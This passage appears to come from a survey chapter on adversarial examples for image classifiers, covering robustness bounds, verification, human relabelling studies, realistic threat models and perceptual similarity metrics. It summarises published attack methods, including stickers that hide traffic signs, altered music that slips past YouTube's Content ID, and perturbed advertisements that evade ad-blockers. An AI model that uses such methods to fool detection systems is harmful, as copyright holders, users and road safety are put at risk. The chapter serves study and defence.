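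The proof depends on how quickly a set of strings grows when one adds all its neighbours. Among sets of a given size, a ball grows most slowly, such as the set of all strings with fewer than a certain number of 1s. Suppose n is 10,000 and the classifier errs on the 1% of strings with the fewest 1s. The number of 1s in a random string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the strings in the error region have fewer than about 4,884. Half of all strings have 5,000 or fewer, and an attacker can move any of these into the error region with at most about 116 flips, little more than 1% of the bits. An error set of the same size but a different shape grows at least as fast, so the attacker needs no more flips.

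Every neighbour of a bit string is as likely as the string itself, so the region around an error is full of data. Natural images make up only a small fraction of possible pixel grids, because adjacent pixels in a photograph tend to be similar and nearly every random grid looks like static. Errors could therefore be surrounded by static that never occurs as an input, or lie in one cluster of images far from all the others. In either case, expanding the error region slightly need not bring in many more real images.

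The bound is also on the number of bits flipped from 0 to 1 or back. For 150,528 bits, the bound of 1.17√n is about 454 flips. In a picture, 454 values changed from one end of the scale to the other could well be visible.

Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the result to any "concentrated" space, in which most of the data lies close to every set that contains at least half of it. All data whose values are independent of one another is concentrated in this sense. Pixel values are not independent, though, and the paper leaves open whether natural images are concentrated.

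### The attack found and the true worst case

There is no formula for the worst perturbation of a neural network's input. The search is non-convex, so the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget, and an attack that climbs the nearest slope may end on a minor one. Any adversarial example it finds proves that the greatest loss is at least that high and the nearest failure at least that close, but a worse one may exist. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore only an upper limit, like the "at most 66.56%" on RobustBench.

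Likewise, a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. *SoundnessBench* (2024) demonstrates this with networks trained to contain known adversarial examples. Its developers kept only the examples that a series of strong attacks had failed to find, and 22 of their 26 networks still had at least seven such examples. These tended to lie very close to the decision boundary. Because the developers planted them, the result doesn't show how common such examples are in ordinary networks.

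Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had seemed to work because they flattened the gradient, which left standard attacks with no slope to follow. Other researchers had already shown that the defences had not removed the errors. The defended networks were also no better than undefended ones at classifying images with Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts earlier.

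Researchers can also bound the worst case from above by calculating a limit on how much any perturbation could change a classifier's output. For the same photograph classifier, Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each layer could magnify a change. Their limits for its eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. A small enough product would guarantee that no adversarial example exists within the budget, but one this large leaves the question open. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) covers ten years of work on networks designed to keep such limits small, so that each answer comes with a radius within which no perturbation can change it.

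Another method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and upper bound for each number inside the network. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no allowed perturbation can succeed. The method often overestimates how much a perturbation can change these numbers because it treats related numbers as independent. For example, if two internal numbers both equal the same pixel, which may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer.

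Verification programs can settle individual cases exactly by splitting the problem into smaller parts and bounding each one. But the problem is NP-hard, and Melis and colleagues note that the running time of exact verifiers grows exponentially in the worst case. They trained one network to be easy to verify, using a "teacher" network trained only to withstand attacks.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six more networks built to be easy to verify. The leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 images and ran out of time on 2,994. For the wide network in the table below, it ran out of time on 14.33% of images, and adding this share to the proved share gives the upper limit.

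| CIFAR-10 network, L∞ budget of 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for verification (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| Its teacher, trained against attacks | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| Wide network (Ladner and colleagues) | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |

The first network's true robust accuracy is therefore known to within about three percentage points. The teacher withstood attack on more images, but the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher may well be the more robust of the two, but its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 72.41%.

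These networks and their images are small. The competition's tests on vision transformers, a more recent type of image network, use versions with only two or three layers because full-sized ones are hard to verify. The proofs also depend on the software being correct. Eight of the competition's 13 verifiers returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once.

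## Why the change is required to be small

Papers on adversarial examples give two reasons for keeping the change small, often without distinguishing them. The logical reason is that the change must leave the correct answer as it was. If it turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, a classifier that answers "5" has made no mistake. The practical reason is that a person who could step in, such as a moderator or a security guard, must not notice the change.

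A change can be easy to see and still leave an image's true class the same. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates changes that a person cannot see from the wider set of changes that preserve the true class. The wider set includes adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns placed over part of a picture.

### When a small change alters the correct answer

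Tramèr and colleagues call the usual kind of adversarial example, in which a small change makes the classifier give up a correct answer, a sensitivity adversarial example. They study the opposite failure, which they call an invariance adversarial example. With f for the classifier and O for the oracle, as before, it is a change δ within the budget for which

f(x + δ) = f(x), but O(x + δ) ≠ O(x).

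Here too the classifier was right about x, but it gives the altered input the same label even though the correct label has changed. The altered input must still have a correct label, so scribbling over a digit until nobody can read it does not count. In the earlier interval example, the classifier failed in this way when the input moved from −0.1 to 0.05.

The definition of an invariance adversarial example also needs a limit on the size of the change. Without one, an attacker could take any 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 and call it an invariance adversarial example for every 8 in the test set.

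A test that rewards a classifier for never changing its answer will reward some mistakes unless every change within the budget preserves the label. If every change does, invariance adversarial examples can exist only outside the budget. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, gives a simple example. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This makes it very robust under the L∞ norm, because most small changes disappear at this step. But a stroke drawn just below the threshold disappears too, so a person may see a 4 where the classifier receives exactly the same black-and-white image as for a 1.

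*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the images within the perturbation budget into two sets, independently of any particular classifier. The true label stays the same in the "oracle-invariant" set and changes in the "oracle-sensitive" set. To pass a standard robustness test, a classifier must give the same answer across both sets.

### Why no simple distance separates the two sets

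One might hope to find a better measure of size, under which changes that matter are always larger than changes that do not. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. In symbols, whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), an aligned distance has

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Lp norms are not aligned with human labels. In one of the paper's examples, a change with an L2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch as it was. A classifier that gives the same answer under every change of that size will still label the pineapple a goldfinch. If the limit is smaller, the test leaves out some of the harmless noise, and the classifier may fail on it. Any collection of photographs with small objects has this problem, because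 a small L2 change is enough to cover a small object.

The same argument holds in general. Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that gives x a new label, and let x₂ be the resulting image. If the distance is misaligned at x, some other image x₁ has the same label as x but is farther from x than x₂ is. With a budget of ε\* or less, the test does not cover x₁, so the classifier may get it wrong. With a budget large enough to include x₁, a classifier that passes the test must give x₂ the same label as x, which is incorrect.

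Tramèr and colleagues then prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance for handwritten digits could pick one labelled example of each of the ten digits and give any new image the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the example 7 than to the other nine examples, so it gets the correct label. The same is true for every digit, so this "nearest-neighbour" rule would never make a mistake. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they receive the same label and 1 if they do not.

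"As hard as" means here that a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other, and doesn't refer to computing time. Alignment is also a very strong condition, since every picture of a panda would have to be closer to every other picture of a panda than to any picture of a gibbon. A robustness test needs only a budget small enough that no allowed change alters the correct label of a test image, and a crude measure such as the L∞ norm can satisfy that. The proof therefore rules out a distance that works at every budget, but it doesn't show whether a particular budget is safe for a particular set of images. Researchers have to show the altered images to people to find that out.

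### Handwritten digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues did this for MNIST, chosen because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for a similar-looking image of a different digit. It could rotate the candidates by up to 20 degrees and shift, slant and resize them. Under the L∞ norm, it then moved every pixel of the original towards the matching pixel of the best candidate, as far as the budget allowed. Under the L0 norm, it grouped the pixels that differed into clusters and tried to copy only the important clusters. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

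Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Change to the digit | Share of digits that people relabelled |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

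The successful L0 changes altered an average of 26 of a digit's 784 pixels. As with other attacks, these rates are only lower limits on the share of digits for which a successful change exists within the budget. The gap between 37% and 88% suggests that the automated search missed many of these changes.

The researchers then tested a published classifier whose developers had proved that it gives the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-made examples. For the automated examples, Tramèr and colleagues report 60% agreement in their introduction and 63% in their detailed results.

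These figures follow almost directly from how often people kept the original label, which was 63% of the time for the automated examples and 12% for the hand-made ones. The classifier still gave the original label on 96% of the automated examples. The proof was correct, but it limited the corrupted-instance risk, which compares the classifier's answer with the original image's label. At this budget, the error-region risk, which compares the answer with the altered image's own label, is far higher.

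Training against ordinary attacks made this problem worse. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, an undefended network had a robust accuracy of 0% but agreed with people on 33% of the digits they had relabelled. A network trained to resist such attacks had a robust accuracy of 92% and agreed with people on none of the relabelled digits. These agreement rates are based on few images, since the automated attack changed people's answer on only 21 of 100 at this budget. But the pattern was the same for every defence the team tried, and agreement fell further as they trained networks with larger budgets.

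Networks also became too insensitive to changes larger than those they were trained to resist. One trained at 0.2 gained almost no robustness at 0.3, where its robust accuracy was only 6%, but it was still worse than an undefended network at recognising digits that people had relabelled after changes of 0.3 or more.

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain how such a network can score well on ordinary digits. Each input has two important numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and in the cleaned-up data used for training it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is almost always right, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its output. Standard tests would therefore rate it as both accurate and extremely robust, but a change just above 0.5 can reverse the sign of the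 first number, and with it the true label, while the classifier's output stays the same.

MNIST has features like the second number, such as the count of pixels brighter than 0.5. This count helps to identify an 8 and is hard to change within the budget, although nobody would define an 8 that way. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks rely less on such features and agree with people more often, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method at the time improved resistance to invariance attacks without giving up resistance to ordinary ones.

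### Attacked photographs in CIFAR-10

The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is roughly a tenth of the budgets in the MNIST study. Tramèr and colleagues note that some defences aim to resist changes of 32/255, even though Sharif and colleagues found that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked the standard budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so the attack succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members labelled the altered versions of these images and later the clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, labelled the altered versions too.

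The three people were right on about 64% of the altered images. If they had recognised all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team classed an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label. In 39% of the 727 invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had produced a fairly convincing picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

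Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for some of the network's errors on the standard test, but its accuracy is still about 17 percentage points below the human estimate.

These are rough estimates from three people who worked on the study. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the clean ones, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the clean ones. Some of the 727 images may therefore have been hard to recognise before they were altered. The network the team attacked was also unusually robust, and earlier research suggests that attacks on such networks are more likely to fool people, so the share of invalid images could be lower for an ordinary network.

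Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the limit by training networks of many sizes on data of varying amount and quality, then extrapolating the results. The forecast levels off near 90% even with unlimited resources. Its closeness to the human estimate fits the idea that some altered images no longer have their original label, but both numbers are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence.

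The same images can affect adversarial training, which creates altered images and teaches the network to give them the original label. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that a perturbation may shift how likely each label is to be correct, even without changing which label is correct. The paper proves that any such shift causes at least a certain amount of label error in the training set.

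For CIFAR-10, it is a fair approximation to assume that a perturbation of up to 8/255 leaves an image's true class unchanged, though this probably fails on several percent of images. These failures matter little when comparing a network that scores 40% with one that scores 70%, but they matter more as scores approach 90%.

### An attack that nobody notices

The practical reason for keeping changes small is to avoid detection. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) gives the usual argument that people notice a visible attack right away and can correct it, while an invisible one alerts no one. *SoK* (2024) formalizes the idea with an imagined observer who has human abilities. Under strict indistinguishability, this observer could never tell that anything was wrong. The paper treats that condition as an ideal and offers a looser one, "stealth", for practical use.

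The argument for small changes assumes that a person is looking at the inputs. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that people cannot always check the inputs to a system that runs at scale. A company whose verification system processes millions of faces would have little reason to automate the work if a person had to check each one. An attacker can also wait until nobody is checking.

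In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined case by case the assumption that the change must be small. They sorted attackers by whether the attacker must start from a given input and by what the attacker must preserve.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with no change that a person could detect | None found |
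| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that would seem genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required message or function | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

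The second and fourth rows differ in whether the attacker needs one particular item or any item of a certain kind. The pirate has to show tonight's boxing match, while the spammer can write a new advertisement. The banned visitor in the third row has even more freedom. The guards have never seen the visitor's undisguised face, so they cannot compare it with the disguise, and a large change works as well as a small one.

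Most research on defences assumes instead that the attacker receives a randomly chosen test image and may change it only within an Lp budget. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that use this setup. The closest match in the table is the indistinguishable perturbation, the only row for which they could not find a real product, service or system where the constraint seemed realistic.

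### Stop signs, pirated streams and advertisements

Papers often motivate small perturbations with the example of a self-driving car that misreads an altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Either method would work in any light and from any angle, and neither would require knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars must handle missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs over.

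The best-known experiment, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), also used visible changes. Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the target classifier assigned their chosen label to every laboratory image and to 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

Commercial cars have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used stickers to try to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four car models sold in the United States. They designed the stickers on publicly available recognition models because the cars' software is secret. Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car had no effect, although one published attack worked every time against a particular function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared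 with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

One likely cause is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it. To hide the sign, the stickers must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the stickers have an independent 90% chance of working at each, the chance that they work every time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The difficulty is making the stickers work reliably, and making them less visible would not help.

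The pirated boxing match is even further from the standard rules, because its viewers want to see the fight and will put up with odd cropping or a recording of a television screen. The attacker only has to evade the automated copyright detector. Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already use such tricks, including hiding films inside 360-degree videos.

*Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) covers a similar case with music. Many detectors identify a song by the peaks in its spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. The researchers built a small neural network that finds these peaks and used its gradient to move them. With large enough changes, 30-second clips of two hit songs got past YouTube's Content ID, but people could still easily recognise the music.

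Because this attack could make a song sound unnatural, they also made a "remix" version, which pushed the peaks towards those of another song. The remix could require a larger change, but it sounded more natural, and a pleasant sound matters more to this attacker than a small perturbation.

Online advertising fits the standard rules better. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a direct answer to Gilmer and colleagues. Some ad-blockers recognise advertisements by their appearance and run in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download the classifier and compute gradients. The network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker, so it cannot try others until one gets through. It also has good reason not to spoil the page or let the user notice the attack. The researchers used perturbations they describe as imperceptible and fooled all seven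 visual classifiers they tested.

This is the best counterexample so far, although it is debatable whether invisibility is strictly required even here. A slightly grainy advertisement might look worse and draw complaints, but it would still reach the user, so the attack would not fail just because someone noticed the grain.

Evidence about real attackers mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) conclude from industry cases that attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial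 Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that some would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics attacked working systems without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. Successful stealthy attacks may go unreported, so this evidence is a better guide to which attacks are common than to which are possible.

### What small changes are still good for

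Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety often helps an attacker. An attacker whose changes are hard to see can deny having made them, and can use the same method for longer before the defender finds out and retrains the model. This favors smaller changes but doesn't set an exact limit on their size. An attacker who cannot find an invisible perturbation can use a visible one and accept that it may stop working sooner.

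Protective perturbations are a later use with a different motive. An artist or photographer perturbs a picture before publishing it so that generative models cannot edit or imitate it well. The change should be nearly invisible, even if no opponent is looking for it, because the owner wants the published picture to look like the original. Owners differ in how much visible damage they will accept.

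The best defence of small budgets is that they test whether a model generalises, which has little to do with attackers. When a change is tiny, the correct answer is usually not in dispute, so an error shows that the model has not learned what people use to recognise the object. Resistance to tiny changes is a minimal test in the sense that a model that fails it will also fail any test that allows those changes and more. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, had hoped that solutions to this toy problem would carry over to harder ones.

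We learn much less about a classifier when it passes a test with small perturbations than when it fails one. When Gilmer and colleagues examined the strongest defence for MNIST, it had withstood many attacks within its L∞ budget of 0.3. They left the digits intact and altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, and the defended network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the network.

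An attacker who is free to choose the input may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In a dissenting passage, Goodfellow argues that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it. He also argues that developers should weigh accuracy on unaltered images against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

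Borji proposes defining an adversarial example as any altered input that a model misclassifies even though its true label is unchanged, however large the alteration. Rotation, blur and visible stickers would all count. Testers would plot accuracy against the size of the change for both people and models, then compare the curves. This definition covers many more realistic failures, but people would again have to label the heavily altered images.

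## How imperceptibility is measured

Only an experiment with people can establish whether a change is visible, but people cannot check every perturbation when an attack tries thousands. Nearly all attacks use a formula instead, usually an Lp norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu et al., 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. One exception to the use of formulas is *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019), which used human judgement to guide a search for altered traffic signs and small photographs that a classifier would get wrong.

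### Where Lp norms and sight disagree

If a picture of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black and white, is shifted one pixel to the right, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. No change to the picture could be larger under any of the usual norms, yet it still looks like the same set of stripes.

Ordinary photographs behave in a similar way, though less drastically. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured the changes to CIFAR-10 photographs of a dog and a horse that other researchers had slightly rotated or shifted to fool a classifier. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the L2 size of the change was at least 15.83. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of at most 1.74 on such images, so a test with that budget would exclude these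 rotations and shifts.

A norm can also be small when the change is obvious, as with the white spot in the earlier table. Goodfellow searched for different handwritten digits that lie close together and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart under L2. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.25 leaves it easy to read but has an L2 size of 7. Under L∞, the first change measures 0.996 and the second 0.25, which is the correct order, but Goodfellow notes that L0 and L1 do better in other cases.

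Sharif and colleagues tested how much people's answers could change within perturbation budgets similar to those in earlier papers. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw adversarial examples from ordinary attacks, which targeted only the classifier. A third group saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well.

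For the L0 test, a team member edited digits by hand in an image editor. For the other two tests, a program altered the image to bring its visual structure closer to or further from the original's while keeping the norm within the budget.

| Images and size of change | Correct, unaltered | Correct, ordinary attack | Correct, made to mislead people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, L0 of 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
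| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The people who saw the edited digits gave wrong answers nearly every time, but they were almost as confident as those who saw the originals. Sharif and colleagues stress that published adversarial examples may still be imperceptible, but that the perturbation budget doesn't guarantee it.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets were large. An L∞ size of 0.1 is more than three times the 8/255 that later became standard. The researchers chose the L2 distance of 6 themselves because they found no published limit. They accept that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller budgets. The task measured only whether people recognised the object, not whether they could see the change.

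### MSE, PSNR and SSIM

Image engineers had their own measures of distortion long before adversarial examples. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes:

MSE = (δ₁² + … + δₙ²)/n = ‖δ‖₂²/n.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the MSE with the square of the largest possible value, M, on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE).

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means less distortion. If every value changes by 8/255 and M = 1, the MSE is (8/255)² and the PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/8), or about 30.1 dB. Halving the change to 4/255 adds about 6 dB.

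For images of a fixed size, MSE and PSNR contain the same information as the L2 norm, so they have the same faults. The 224 by 224 image with the white spot also has a PSNR of 30.1 dB. The rotated and shifted photographs have a PSNR of 10.9 dB or less, which would normally indicate severe damage.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) was an attempt to get closer to human vision. It compares two images one small window at a time. If μ₀ and μ are the average values in a window of the original and the altered image, σ₀ and σ the standard deviations, and σ₀₁ the covariance (how far the two windows vary together), then

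SSIM = [(2μ₀μ + C₁)/(μ₀² + μ² + C₁)] × [(2σ₀σ + C₂)/(σ₀² + σ² + C₂)] × [(σ₀₁ + C₃)/(σ₀σ + C₃)].

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. The constants prevent division by zero, and for pixel values between 0 and 1 they are usually 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.00045. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

SSIM can give very different scores to changes with the same PSNR, as three changes at 30.1 dB show. Brightening a mid-grey window by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998. Randomly moving each value in a uniform grey window up or down by 8/255 gives about 0.48. The same random noise gives about 0.99 in a strongly textured window whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2. People also find grain easier to see in a clear sky than in grass.

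However, averaging the window scores can hide a local change. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, only 169 of the picture's 47,524 windows touch the white spot, so even if all 169 score close to 0, the whole picture scores about 0.996.

Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can score similar images too low and different images too high. The rotated or shifted horse had an SSIM of only 0.36. A portrait of the actress Judi Dench scored 0.95 against a version with the face of the actor Daniel Craig, but 0.87 against a copy with random noise. Combining measures doesn't automatically help, because if two measures each reject some harmless changes, requiring a change to pass both will reject at least as many as either does alone.

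### Finding the point where a change becomes visible

Sen and colleagues measured visibility directly by showing people a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and having them press an arrow key to make a change slightly stronger each time. Participants stopped when they first noticed a difference, a point psychologists call the just-noticeable difference. They could also step back to the original. The researchers kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

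The design could test all Lp norms at once. If s values in an image each change by a steps, the size of the change is a·s^(1/p) for every p above zero. Two changes that affect the same number of values by the same number of steps are therefore equally large under all these norms. If any of these norms matched human sight, people should notice both changes at the same number of steps.

The size at which people noticed a change depended on which pixels and colours it affected. On the cat image, a change to the red component of 288 scattered pixels became visible at a median of 62 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, but people noticed it at 37 steps when the pixels were around the cat's eyes. On the panda image, people noticed a change to the red component of 288 scattered pixels at 57.5 steps, but noticed at 31 steps when the 288 changed values were all three colour components of 96 pixels.

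A change that covered more of the picture could be harder to see. People noticed a change to a central square of the panda picture at a median of 6 steps, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change easier to notice.

Visibility also depended on the kind of pattern. On the macaw, an adversarial pattern became visible at a median L2 size of about 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale, while lowering the contrast by moving every value towards mid-grey became visible only at about 4,402. These sizes correspond to PSNRs of 42 dB and 29.5 dB, so no single PSNR limit would have separated visible from invisible changes even for this one picture.

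SSIM, the earth mover's distance and distances between a neural network's internal values all failed the same kind of test. The earth mover's distance measures how much work it takes to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into another's. When people first noticed a change to the macaw, the median network distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for an adversarial pattern. That gap is unsurprising because the attack had targeted the same network, so it was bound to disturb the network's internal values.

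Of the measures tested, the L3 norm varied least at the point where changes became visible, so it was the best approximation, though still a poor one. The experiment used only three photographs and ten patterns of change, so it is better evidence against the other measures than for L3.

### LPIPS and perceptual budgets

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, also uses a network's internal numbers, but takes them from several layers. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes. The calculation has four steps:

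1. Run both images through a trained image classifier and record the outputs of the chosen layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of numbers so that its L2 length is 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector φ(x) for each image and take the L2 distance between the two vectors:

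d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The original version also weights the numbers to fit human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* omits these weights and uses the distance as a perturbation budget. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ with the greatest loss, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

This budget is harder to work with than an Lp norm, because calculating the distance means running a network. The paper, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, offers two methods. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent takes repeated small steps that raise the loss, and after each one moves the image back inside the budget if it has strayed. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack maximises

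loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

so there is no penalty inside the budget and a growing one outside it. If the result is still outside, the attack multiplies λ by ten and tries again.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well LPIPS matches human perception. They showed people an original photograph and an altered one for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and asked whether the two were the same or different. They tested seven kinds of attack, including ones that bend or recolour the image, at three strengths each, and collected about 14,000 answers.

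When computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of its image pairs that people called different. Even distances computed with untrained networks with random weights matched people's answers better than the L2 norm did.

The 0.94 applies to averages over many images. It shows that LPIPS ranks kinds and strengths of attack well by visibility, but an individual image could still be far from the trend.

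The same study lets readers compare attacks that are similarly visible. Each success rate below is against a classifier trained to resist that kind of attack.

| Attack and budget | Pairs that people called different | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2, 1,200 on the 0-to-255 scale | 12% | 59.0% |
| LPIPS of 0.5, projected gradient | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPIPS of 0.25, Lagrangian | 14% | 76.5% |
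| LPIPS of 0.5, Lagrangian | 27% | 98.4% |

At roughly equal visibility, the attacks with an LPIPS budget succeeded more often. The paper calls its Lagrangian attack imperceptible at a budget of 0.5. That is generous, because people judged 27% of the pairs of original and attacked images to be different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs.

The LPIPS budget was also useful in training. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, a classifier trained against attacks within this budget kept 32.5% accuracy, counting an image as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under all of five other attacks. Classifiers trained against L2 and L∞ attacks kept 12.3% and 0.5%, respectively. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that equally visible changes of different kinds have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp norms, so an Lp budget large enough to cover them all would be too large to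 train with.

### Attacks on the metrics themselves

A metric built from a neural network may share the network's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this with sets of one reference image and two distorted versions of it. They kept the 12,227 sets in which every person asked had judged the same version closer to the reference. They then perturbed that version, changing each pixel value by less than four steps on the 0-to-255 scale, until the metric ranked it as farther from the reference than the other version.

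| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Rankings reversed by the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% |
| LPIPS with VGG, a larger network | 89.8% | 88% |
| DISTS, another learned metric | 91.3% | 21% |

The last column covers only the sets on which the metric had agreed with people. LPIPS matched human judgement best on clean comparisons but was among the easiest to fool. DISTS, which is designed to tolerate small differences in texture, did nearly as well on clean comparisons and resisted the attack better than any other metric in the table. A metric can therefore match human judgement well without being less robust.

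Changing a single pixel reversed 82% of the rankings by LPIPS with AlexNet. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that their changes were imperceptible and didn't test this with other people. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so a single changed pixel may sometimes have been visible.

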